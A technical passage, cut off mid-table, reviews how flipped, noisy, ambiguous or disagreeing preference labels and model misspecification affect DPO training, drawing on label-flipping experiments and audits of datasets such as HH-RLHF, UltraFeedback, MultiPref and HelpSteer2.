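Larger samples remove sampling error but not bias. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each sample has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ε. Their argument relies on counting the flipped samples, which is enough only if the flips are independent of the embeddings.

Luo and colleagues simulated the other case by tying label flips to a feature that does not affect the true preference. DPO's average angle error was 0.591 radians (34 degrees), compared with 0.153 radians with correct labels. The error grew from 0.277 at a flip rate of 10% to 1.016 at 40%, where no method recovered the direction.

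Luo and colleagues also changed the features from a normal distribution to a skewed one, so the flips alone do not explain the rise from 0.383 to 0.591. With normally distributed features, the same content-dependent flips did no more harm than random ones. The flips were concentrated on pairs where, say, response A was much longer than response B. If A is the better response in half of those pairs, reversing their labels favours length as often as it counts against it, and the effects cancel. With skewed features the split is uneven, so the model wrongly learns to favour longer or shorter responses. Real annotators could do more damage if they systematically choose the longer answer.

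Unequal weighting helped little here. The method of Luo and colleagues had the lowest angle error, 0.566, which closes about 6% of the gap between plain DPO and correct labels. Unequal weighting helped much more with careless mistakes in easy comparisons. When only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction could have their labels flipped, at overall flip rates of 5% or 10%, per-pair weighting reduced the angle error from plain DPO's 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 that correct labels gave.

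But a global correction did almost as well, at 0.093. It uses the statistician John Copas's likelihood from 1988, which puts the flip formula directly into the loss:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

Every pair still has the same loss weight and assumed flip rate, but the gradient coefficient no longer approaches its maximum as the model's disagreement with the label grows. At an assumed flip rate of 10%, a pair with a margin of −3 has a coefficient of 0.26 β, compared with 0.95 β in plain DPO. Plain DPO therefore handles this kind of error badly because its loss makes no allowance for wrong labels, not because it weights pairs equally.

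Some label errors leave no evidence that a correction method could use. Luo and colleagues describe a case where labels are flipped on exactly the pairs where the true preference disagrees with some other preference. Except for near-ties, the recorded labels then match the other preference perfectly. DPO moves toward that preference, and their method, which starts from the DPO solution, stays there. For example, if annotators always chose the more confident answer when it conflicted with the more accurate one, their labels would look like clean data from people who value confidence.

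### When the model cannot fit the true preferences

Maximum likelihood also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true margins. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no such setting exists, DPO finds only the closest fit, even with unlimited and correct Bradley-Terry labels. It measures closeness by summing the misfit on each comparison, weighted by how often that comparison occurs in the data. These frequencies determine where the errors fall, though they wouldn't matter if the model could fit every comparison.

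Their example has one prompt and three responses with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is the best and the third the worst. The reference model gives each response the same probability. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1

The model can raise the first response's log-probability only by lowering the second's, and the third's always stays halfway between them. The true order has the first response in the middle, so no value of θ can reproduce that order.

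If the dataset contains each of the three comparisons equally often, the best fit has βθ = −0.43. This fit correctly ranks the second response highest, but it ranks the third above the first. With β = 1, the average score of the model's responses rises from 1.00 to 1.17.

Now suppose that comparisons between the first and third responses are ten times as common as those for each of the other two pairs. Most judges prefer the first response to the third, and the model can fit that majority only with a positive θ. The best fit moves to βθ = 0.40, which puts the best response last. The average score falls to 0.90, lower than before training. This happens even though every label is drawn from the true preferences, every pair has the same loss weight, and data is plentiful. The model starts to rank the second-best response above the best once comparisons between the first and third are about 3.65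 times as common as those for each of the other pairs.

Gopalan and colleagues chose an extreme case, with one parameter for three responses. A language model can fit almost any margins on its training pairs. But it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so fitting the training pairs also determines the margins on text that nobody has compared. How often this reverses an order in practice is an empirical question. The example does show that equal loss weights are not neutral when the model fits poorly, because a comparison that appears ten times gets ten times the weight of one that appears once.

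### When judges want different things

Random flips can prevent a Bradley-Terry model from fitting the data, because its margins must add up. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, then A must beat C by 6. With 20% of labels flipped at random, these margins shrink to 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38, and no set of scores can produce all three. This is a special case of a more general result, because a dataset with 20% random flips looks exactly like one from a population in which a fifth of the judges have the opposite tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model but their scores differ, a single Bradley-Terry model generally cannot describe the group.

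They also show that in this case, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any scores, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from those in the dataset. Random flips change every Borda count in the same way, so the order stays the same even though the margins no longer add up. When judges really disagree, however, the order can depend on which alternatives the dataset contains.

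In one of their examples, half of the judges score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but reverses that order at 4%. More data would not prevent the reversal, because the change in sampling changes the Borda counts. The first two responses are nearly tied in a direct vote, with 50.2% of judges preferring the second, so a small change in sampling can reverse their order. The way a dataset was sampled therefore matters most on ambiguous pairs.

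In a second example, a third of the judges strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average score of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But a medium summary beats either alternative in 50.3% of votes, so DPO ranks it first. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, DPO would write medium summaries 36% of the time. A model that maximised the average score, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference, would write them 2% of the time.

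Shirali and colleagues found the same effects in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count and the average score ranked different answers first. A moderate change in how often each answer served as an alternative also changed the Borda winner.

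Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the model should aim for. The Borda count gives every judge one vote per comparison, whereas the average score gives more influence to people with strong preferences. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that, under mild conditions, only averages, possibly with unequal weights for different groups, lead to the same best model for every set of scores that fits the data. Someone who doubts that scores are comparable between people could still prefer the Borda count. But the dependence on sampling is hard to defend under either view, because changing the sampling doesn't change the judges' opinions.

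Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels, however many, do not contain enough information to identify the average score, so reweighting individual pairs cannot recover it. If the dataset records which labels came from the same person, a partial correction is possible with as few as two labels per person.

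## How many preference labels are wrong or ambiguous

Published audits of preference data measure the flip rate only indirectly, by counting how often a label disagrees with another source, such as a second annotator, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), the disagreement rate ranges from about 15% to 39% across audits. How many of these disagreements are labelling errors depends on assumptions that the audits can't test.

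### Where the 25% figure comes from

Researchers often repeat that 25 to 30% of HH-RLHF labels are noise. Im and Li put it at "more than 25%". The lower figure comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used reward models rather than new human judgments. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues concluded only that these labels may be incorrect.

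The upper figure may come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which lists noise rates of roughly 28 to 30% for Anthropic's data. But those rates measure how often a language model's labels differ from reference labels, so they count the language model's mistakes and not the annotators'. Gao and colleagues also treat a reward model as wrong when it disagrees with the reference label, whereas Wang and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong.

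Wang and colleagues compared their scores with GPT-4's judgements. They sorted held-out pairs by average score difference and had GPT-4 label them in groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 96% of the pairs with the highest differences, 54% of those near zero and only 16% of those with the lowest. The labels with the lowest differences are therefore probably mostly wrong, if GPT-4 is a fair judge, while those just below zero are closer to random. The 25% includes both kinds. In one pair with an average difference of almost exactly zero, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user wants.

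In another test, Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the two lowest-scoring tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved them. Flipped labels would explain this result, but so would honest minority opinions. Wang and colleagues had selected these pairs because their labels go against the general pattern in the data, and a model trained only on such pairs will learn the reverse pattern.

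Even a perfect reward model would contradict many legitimate labels. If judges labelled carefully and three in four agreed on every pair in a dataset, the model would contradict 25% of the labels, and those labels would fit DPO's Bradley-Terry assumption exactly.

### Other counts for the same dataset

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in several datasets with Cleanlab, a software library that uses a classifier's predictions to flag suspicious labels. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another collection of human preferences, but 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

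These differences probably come more from the classification task than from the annotators. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the classifier judged each response on its own. An annotator may have chosen a mediocre response because the alternative was worse, and the response alone would not show that. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, which a classifier can predict more easily.

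A language model shown both responses gives a lower count. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a selection of HH-RLHF pairs, each alongside a pair with a similar prompt and a seemingly conflicting label, and asked whether either label was wrong. Gemini reported a labelling error for about a third of the pairs that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. Among randomly selected pairs, it reported an error for 14.9% in the training set and 18.4% in the test set.

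That count depends heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues repeated the test-set audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models and Gemini all agreed on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, while at least two of the three models confirmed 118 and all three confirmed 38. If requiring unanimity reduced the error rate for random test pairs in the same proportion, it would fall from 18.4% to less than 4%.

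Song and colleagues also asked three other models simply which response was better. The models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of test pairs, twice the share that Gemini judged faulty in the random sample. Disagreement with a label is therefore a much weaker finding than a judgement that the label is wrong, even when both come from models.

| Comparison used for HH-RLHF | Share in disagreement or judged faulty |
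|---|---|
| Ten reward models trained on the same pairs (Wang and colleagues) | about 25% of training pairs |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39% of samples |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a conflicting pair for comparison (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% of random training pairs, 18.4% of random test pairs |
| Three language models choosing the better response (Song and colleagues) | about 37% of test pairs |

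### One reward model applied to five datasets

HH-RLHF is an old dataset, and many developers now use others for DPO. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five of these other datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then checked whether the chosen response in each pair had the higher score.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the labels | Pairs that the reward model contradicts |
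|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback | 20–30% |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | High-scoring pairs from other open datasets | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | Scores from GPT-4 | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Average human ratings | 20–30% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | Working code against code with inserted bugs | Fewer |

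The similar rates are not four independent findings, because TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback and the same reward model, FsfairX, scored all the datasets. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP, so it was not a fully independent check on the labels. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a second reward model, Skywork-Reward, on TuluDPO and ORPO and found similar distributions of score differences. This makes a quirk of FsfairX a less likely explanation, but the two models could still share biases.

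Many of the contradictions probably involve near-ties. In HelpSteer2, the score differences cluster around zero, so a small error in either the human ratings or the reward model can reverse the preference. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Labels are less ambiguous in Code-Preference-Pairs, because its makers inserted the bugs themselves and knew which version worked.

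### What agreement rates imply

Comparing different people's labels avoids the biases of reward models, but it doesn't give an error rate either. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and of 72.6% among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data. For MT-Bench, Gao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 19 to 37% between crowd workers and the reference labels, or agreement of 63 to 81%.

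Each of these rates could result from very different amounts of error. The table shows three extreme cases, assuming that mistakes are independent and that two judges agree half the time on pairs where each is equally likely to choose either response.

| Data | Agreement | Labels wrong if one judge is always right | Labels wrong if both judges err equally often | Coin-toss pairs if nobody makes mistakes |
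|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 37% | 25% | 74% |
| OpenAI, training labellers | 72.6% | 27% | 16% | 55% |
| MT-Bench, crowd workers and reference labels | 63–81% | 19–37% | 11–25% | 38–74% |

Gao and colleagues treat every label that differs from the reference as noise. This is reasonable if the reference comes from experts checking facts, but less so if the experts have their own tastes. MultiPref's experts often disagree with each other, which suggests that experts do have their own tastes.

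### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues used the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find pairs on which annotators preferred different responses. They left out pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side considered their choice significantly better.

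Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded the samples with the most disagreement, so anyone who used only that version would underestimate how often annotators differ.

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. They developed the categories on 100 examples from each dataset, and three of them then categorised 50 new examples from each to test whether their choices agreed.

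| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The categories overlap, so their shares do not add up to 100%. In one example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response, the model describes itself as a database in ordinary prose, and in the other it displays a command prompt. Neither response is wrong, because the user didn't say what kind of pretending they wanted.

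The last row comes closest to plain error. It covers pairs where a response contains a mistake that some annotators may have missed or considered less serious than others did. One of the conflicting labels may still be right, so the row isn't a count of flipped labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The samples are small and the coders agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), so the ranking of the causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

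A split between annotators doesn't show whether the pair is ambiguous or someone made a mistake. Suppose, ignoring ties, that every pair has a clearly better response and each annotator independently picks the wrong one about 12% of the time. Four annotators would then split on 39% of pairs, the share in MultiPref. They would also split on 39% if nobody made mistakes and 45% of pairs were coin tosses. The way the four votes divide helps to distinguish these cases, which is impossible with only one label per pair. About 16% of the splits would be two against two in the first case, and 43% in the second.

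A large difference in reward model scores against a label doesn't establish that people would call the label wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Skywork-Reward with 27 billion parameters on MultiPref. The model gave its higher-scored response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on the better response, and still 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models' score differences were generally about as large on divisive pairs as on pairs with high agreement.

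### Errors that depend on content

Some labelling mistakes are close to random, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. Others depend on the content of the responses, and these can teach the model a false preference that more data won't remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators may prefer a fluent but wrong answer. It also notes that labels can drift over time, so errors would also depend on when a batch was labelled.

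Preferences about length can reflect both taste and bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that preference labels often favour long answers overall, even though individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want. Choosing the longer answer is an error if the annotator was supposed to judge accuracy and took length as a sign of it, but not if the annotator values the detail.

Song and colleagues audited HelpSteer2 and found invented citations, wrong calendar dates and ignored formatting instructions among the responses with the highest helpfulness rating. They suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is false, but they did not test this explanation with new raters. In HH-RLHF, they found pairs where the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

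*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in two datasets that inconsistent annotators skew labels in particular directions, rather than only adding random variation. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer votes can change a close majority by chance, but a consistent shift in the average is harder to explain that way.

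Audits based on reward models are likely to miss errors that most annotators make. If most annotators mistake length for quality, a reward model trained on their labels will score longer answers higher, and the audit won't flag the labels that are wrong for that reason. Language models used as judges often favour long or neatly formatted answers too, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The audits can therefore overcount errors by including honest minority opinions, and undercount them by missing mistakes that the auditing model also makes.

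Checking facts can expose some of the mistakes that annotators share, but it can't settle disagreements about length or tone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curated preference data for reward models, relabelled a human-verified dataset in several ways. People working without a language model matched the verified labels less often than people working with one, particularly on questions with objective answers, where models with tools could verify claims.

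## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers measure the harm from wrong labels by adding errors themselves. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs, train a model with plain DPO, and test it on prompts or pairs they left untouched. They repeat this at several flip rates to see how performance changes as the labels get worse. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by almost 15 percentage points in one experiment and about 4 in another, and had no measurable effect in a third.

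### Plain DPO on UltraFeedback

In the newest experiment, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels flipped. They ran each setting with three random seeds, set β to 0.01 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They measured win rates on 2,000 prompts against a model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm.

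After two epochs, the win rate was 50.0% with no flips, 45.9% at a flip rate of 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.8 points, so differences between runs can't explain the decline. Luo and colleagues also compared models trained for one epoch with the same two-epoch baseline.

| Epochs | Flip rate ε | Epochs × (1 − 2ε) | Win rate | Pairwise accuracy |
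|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

We can use the third column to test a simple explanation. If flipped and clean labels push the model in opposite directions along shared features, flipping a fraction ε of the labels reduces the net push at the start of training to 1 − 2ε of its clean value. Two epochs with 30% of the labels flipped should then move the model about as far as 0.8 epochs with none flipped. The win rates fit this well. They rise steadily with the product of the number of epochs and 1 − 2ε, and the two runs with a product of 0.8 differ by less than one point.

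In this experiment, random flips therefore seem to act mainly like shorter training. Pairwise accuracy is consistent with that, because it stays between 64.7% and 66.7% and, after one epoch, rises slightly with the flip rate. The match is only approximate evidence, since the learning rate changes during a run and two half-length runs are not equivalent to one full-length run.

If flips only slow the model down, a developer could compensate by training for longer. But Luo and colleagues stopped after two epochs, when the model trained on the original labels may still have been improving, since its second epoch had raised its win rate by 12 points. Also, with β at 0.01, a pair reaches a margin of 1 only when the chosen response has gained 100 more in log-probability than the rejected one. We can therefore probably learn little from the experiment about the late phase of training, when flipped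 pairs can dominate the gradient and the model can memorise their labels.

### Why some behaviours tolerate more flips

A single win rate on UltraFeedback averages over many kinds of preference. Im and Li looked at individual preferences instead, using Anthropic's persona statements, short texts that express a trait or its opposite. The two traits they chose were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate with each other).

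They trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with plain DPO for two epochs, with β set to 0.1. They varied the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points and averaged ten runs at each step. The responses were at most six tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They measured pairwise accuracy on a held-out tenth of the data.

Accuracy on the acausal-trade statements stayed close to its original level over a wide range of flip rates, whereas accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall in an almost straight line. Im and Li attribute this difference to how well the model's embeddings separate the two sides of each trait, which they measured as the distance between the two sides' average embeddings.

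They repeated the test with a smaller model and with a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On both traits, the instruction-trained model withstood flips best and the smallest model worst. Models with greater separation withstood flips better, but beyond a certain separation the improvement was marginal. The damage from a given flip rate therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. A model that already represents a distinction clearly needs little information from the labels, perhaps only which side to prefer.

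With only two traits and three models, however, the effect of separation is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences. Model size and instruction training could help a model resist label noise by means other than separation. Im and Li avoided this problem in simulations that trained a linear model on artificial embeddings with 512 dimensions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates when they clustered each of the two groups of embeddings more tightly, or raised the number of samples from 200 towards 2,000. This supports their explanation, but only in a setting built to match their theory.

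The persona task is also unusually tolerant of noisy labels, because every pair in a dataset concerns the same trait and the correct labels easily outweigh the flipped ones. A general dataset such as UltraFeedback mixes preferences that a model separates well with others that it barely represents. The same flip rate could leave the first kind intact and erase the second, and an average win rate wouldn't show which preferences were lost.

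### Two experiments from 2024

Earlier experiments used older models but tested higher flip rates. Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used the plain DPO loss with β set to 0.5.

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown errors by generating the labels themselves. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers then flipped between 5 and 50% of the labels. The reward model's original labels count as correct by definition, so the error rate is known exactly. The same reward model later judged the trained model's responses against those of the starting model.

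Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in flipped labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, where the trained model won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model, but at 50% it won fewer than half.

Later papers sometimes cite results from the steep part of this curve as if they applied to the whole curve. For example, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ROPO* that a 10% increase in noise may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%, but don't mention that this applies only to labels that are already close to random.

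Liang and colleagues did find a large drop at a low flip rate in their own experiments. They trained GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts and Pythia-2.8B to continue dialogues from HH-RLHF, using plain DPO among other methods. They then used Qwen-Max, a commercial language model, to compare the trained models' outputs with those of the starting model.

| Flip rate | Plain DPO, Reddit summaries | Plain DPO, HH-RLHF |
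|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2% | 58.3% |
| 10% | 58.6% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| 30% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| 40% | 46.7% | 59.2% |

The summarisation model lost 14.6 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, but no more when 20% were. Neither cancelling pushes nor memorised errors would obviously produce that pattern. With about 4,300 test prompts, chance variation in the judging should be less than a point, so differences between training runs are a more likely cause. Another method in the same comparison gained 19 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, which also suggests that single runs were unstable. The overall decline from 73% to 47% is better evidence than the size of the first drop.

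On HH-RLHF, flipping labels made no clear difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that the starting model had little room to improve, because they had already fine-tuned it on the preferred responses from the same dataset. Yet DPO did improve it, by about as much with 40% of the labels flipped as with the original labels. Either a very weak signal was enough, or much of the improvement had little to do with which response the labels favoured. A run with 50% flipped would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

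### Why the estimates differ

All four experiments include plain DPO, but they differ in almost everything else.

| Experiment | Model | Source of the original labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Scores from GPT-4 | Win rate against DPO on the original labels, judged by a separate reward model |
| Im and Li | Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters | The trait each statement expresses | Pairwise accuracy |
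| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large | A reward model | Win rate against the starting model, judged by the same reward model |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-J-6B and Pythia-2.8B | Human annotators | Win rate against the starting model, judged by Qwen-Max |

The choice of baseline alone can considerably change how much harm flipped labels appear to do. Cho and colleagues, whose training recipe Luo and colleagues reused, found that the starting model won 21.6% of its comparisons with one-epoch DPO. If win rates between models combine as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the results of Luo and colleagues can be converted to win rates against the starting model. Their two-epoch models would then win about 86% of comparisons with no flips, 84% at a flip rate of 10%, 81% at 20% and 76% at 30%. Flipping 30% of the labels would lower the win rate by 10 points instead of 15.5, and flipping 10% would lower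 it by 2 points instead of 4.

This helps explain the shape of Gao and colleagues' curve. A trained model that usually beats a weak baseline can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons. Differences become visible only as the labels become nearly random and the win rate falls towards 50%. But the baseline can't explain the sudden drop that Liang and colleagues found with summaries, since they also compared their models with the starting model.

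A second epoch of training made the relative harm from flipped labels worse only at a flip rate of 30%. By the same conversion, one-epoch models would have win rates of 45.4% at a flip rate of 10%, 41.5% at 20% and 37.1% at 30% against a one-epoch model trained on the original labels. After two epochs, the win rates at 10% and 20% are almost unchanged, but the win rate at 30% falls to 34.5%.

The effect of β is less clear. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference, which might limit the damage from flipped pairs, but it also means those pairs can dominate the gradient after less movement. At the 0.5 used by Gao and colleagues, the two responses' gains in log-probability need to differ by only 2 to give a margin of 1, which takes much less movement than at the 0.01 used by Luo and colleagues. When Gao and colleagues varied β, higher values did not protect the model, and with random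 flips in the summarisation data they sometimes made it worse.

Judges also differ in how closely their preferences match the labels. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the results, so anything the trained model learned from correct labels raised its score. That may be why they still detected a benefit at a flip rate of 45%. When human annotators supply the labels and Qwen-Max judges the results, some of what the model learns may not improve its score.

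### Flips on top of existing errors

Most real datasets already contain wrong labels, so an injected flip rate of zero does not mean the labels are clean. The original error rate and the injected flip rate don't simply add up, because flipping a wrong label makes it right.

Suppose 25 of 100 labels are wrong, and a researcher flips a random 20%. On average, 5 of the 25 wrong labels become right, which leaves 20 wrong. Of the 75 right labels, 15 become wrong. The total is 35, not 45. In general, if a is the original error rate and b is the injected flip rate, the combined rate is

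a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

With an original noise rate of 25%, flipping 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the labels gives combined rates of 30, 35, 40 and 45%. The experiment therefore covers only rates from 25 to 45%, and doesn't directly test the effect of cleaning the data.

If a is the original error rate and b is the injected flip rate, the share of the signal that survives is (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). The original errors in this example leave 50% of the signal, and injecting 20% flips reduces that to 30%. Those flips remove 40% of the existing signal regardless of the original error rate, but the original rate does affect how close the result comes to random labels. If the curve of Gao and colleagues applied, injecting 30% into perfect labels would stay in the range where harm is mild, while injecting 30% into labels with 25% errors would reach the edge of the range where harm rises steeply.

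Existing errors could therefore explain part of the steeper decline that Liang and colleagues saw with human-labelled summaries, but not all of it. If a quarter of those labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of them would bring the combined error rate to 45%. Gao and colleagues still found a benefit at that rate, but Liang and colleagues did not. Im and Li used persona statements because they considered HH-RLHF too noisy for a clean baseline.

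The formula also works when the original "errors" are honest minority preferences. Gao and colleagues tested a second type of noise, in which they drew labels at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities from the reward model's scores. They adjusted a temperature to reach each noise rate, and higher temperatures made the labels more random. Their settings imply that at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, about 21% of labels on the summaries and 29% on the helpfulness data would favour the lower-scoring response.

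### What random flips leave out

Random flips mostly weaken the right preference, whereas mistakes that depend on content can lead the model to learn a wrong preference. But natural errors may fall mainly on close comparisons, where choosing the worse response does little harm. A natural error rate of 20% could therefore do either more harm or less than flipping 20% of labels at random.

Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise: random flips, Bradley-Terry labels, and labels from a reward model with random error added to each score. The last two put most of the wrong labels on pairs with similar scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. This suggests that errors on close pairs are no less harmful than errors elsewhere, at least for T5-Large. However, none of the three favours a particular feature such as length, so the comparison doesn't cover the kind of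 error that theory predicts will do the most harm.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues used labels with natural errors. They had Qwen-Max label 80,000 new pairs of Reddit summaries, without human checks, and added them to the original training data. DPO's win rate rose from 73.2% to 78.4%, even though some of the new labels were presumably wrong. But Qwen-Max was also the judge, so if it consistently preferred a certain style over accuracy, for example, a model that learned this preference would have scored higher.

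The test data also closely resemble the training data. Luo and colleagues used new UltraFeedback prompts, Im and Li used new statements about the same trait, and the 2024 experiments used unseen examples of the same tasks. A model that had memorised misleading details might do worse on an unfamiliar task without doing worse on these tests.

These runs also can't show how much of the harm comes from equal weighting, since plain DPO gives every pair the same loss weight at every flip rate. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, someone who knew which 30% of the labels were flipped could reverse them and recover the full 15.5 points, or drop them and train on the remaining 13,900 or so pairs. A real method has to guess which labels are flipped, and each wrong guess weakens or reverses a good label. Some of the harm may also come from the shape of the loss, which a global correction can change while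 keeping the weights equal. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers have to change only how much each pair counts and keep the rest of the training the same, including the corrupted labels.

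## Experiments with ambiguous and difficult pairs

Preference pairs can worsen DPO's results even when their labels aren't clearly wrong, if the two responses are nearly equal or the difference is too hard for the model to learn. In three experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-ties slightly lowered plain DPO's best scores. In another study, leaving out the half of the data that was hardest for models raised win rates by 10 to 16 points but lowered scores on maths problems.

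### Adding near-ties to plain DPO

Developers often remove close comparisons before training. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team kept only the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping such pairs in the training data.

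Two of their experiments trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, to translate. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the higher-scoring one counted as chosen. Ties made up half of the combined training set.

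In the third experiment, Pythia-2.8B learned to summarise Reddit posts. The dataset has human labels but no quality scores, so Chen, Yang and colleagues first trained a DPO model on all of it and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. About 15% of the pairs became ties. PairRM, a reward model, then compared the trained models' summaries with 256 written by people.

The table gives each method's best result over several values of β. Its last two columns show variants of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome.

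| Task and measure | Starting model | Plain DPO, clear pairs only | Plain DPO with ties | Rao-Kupper variant with ties | Davidson variant with ties |
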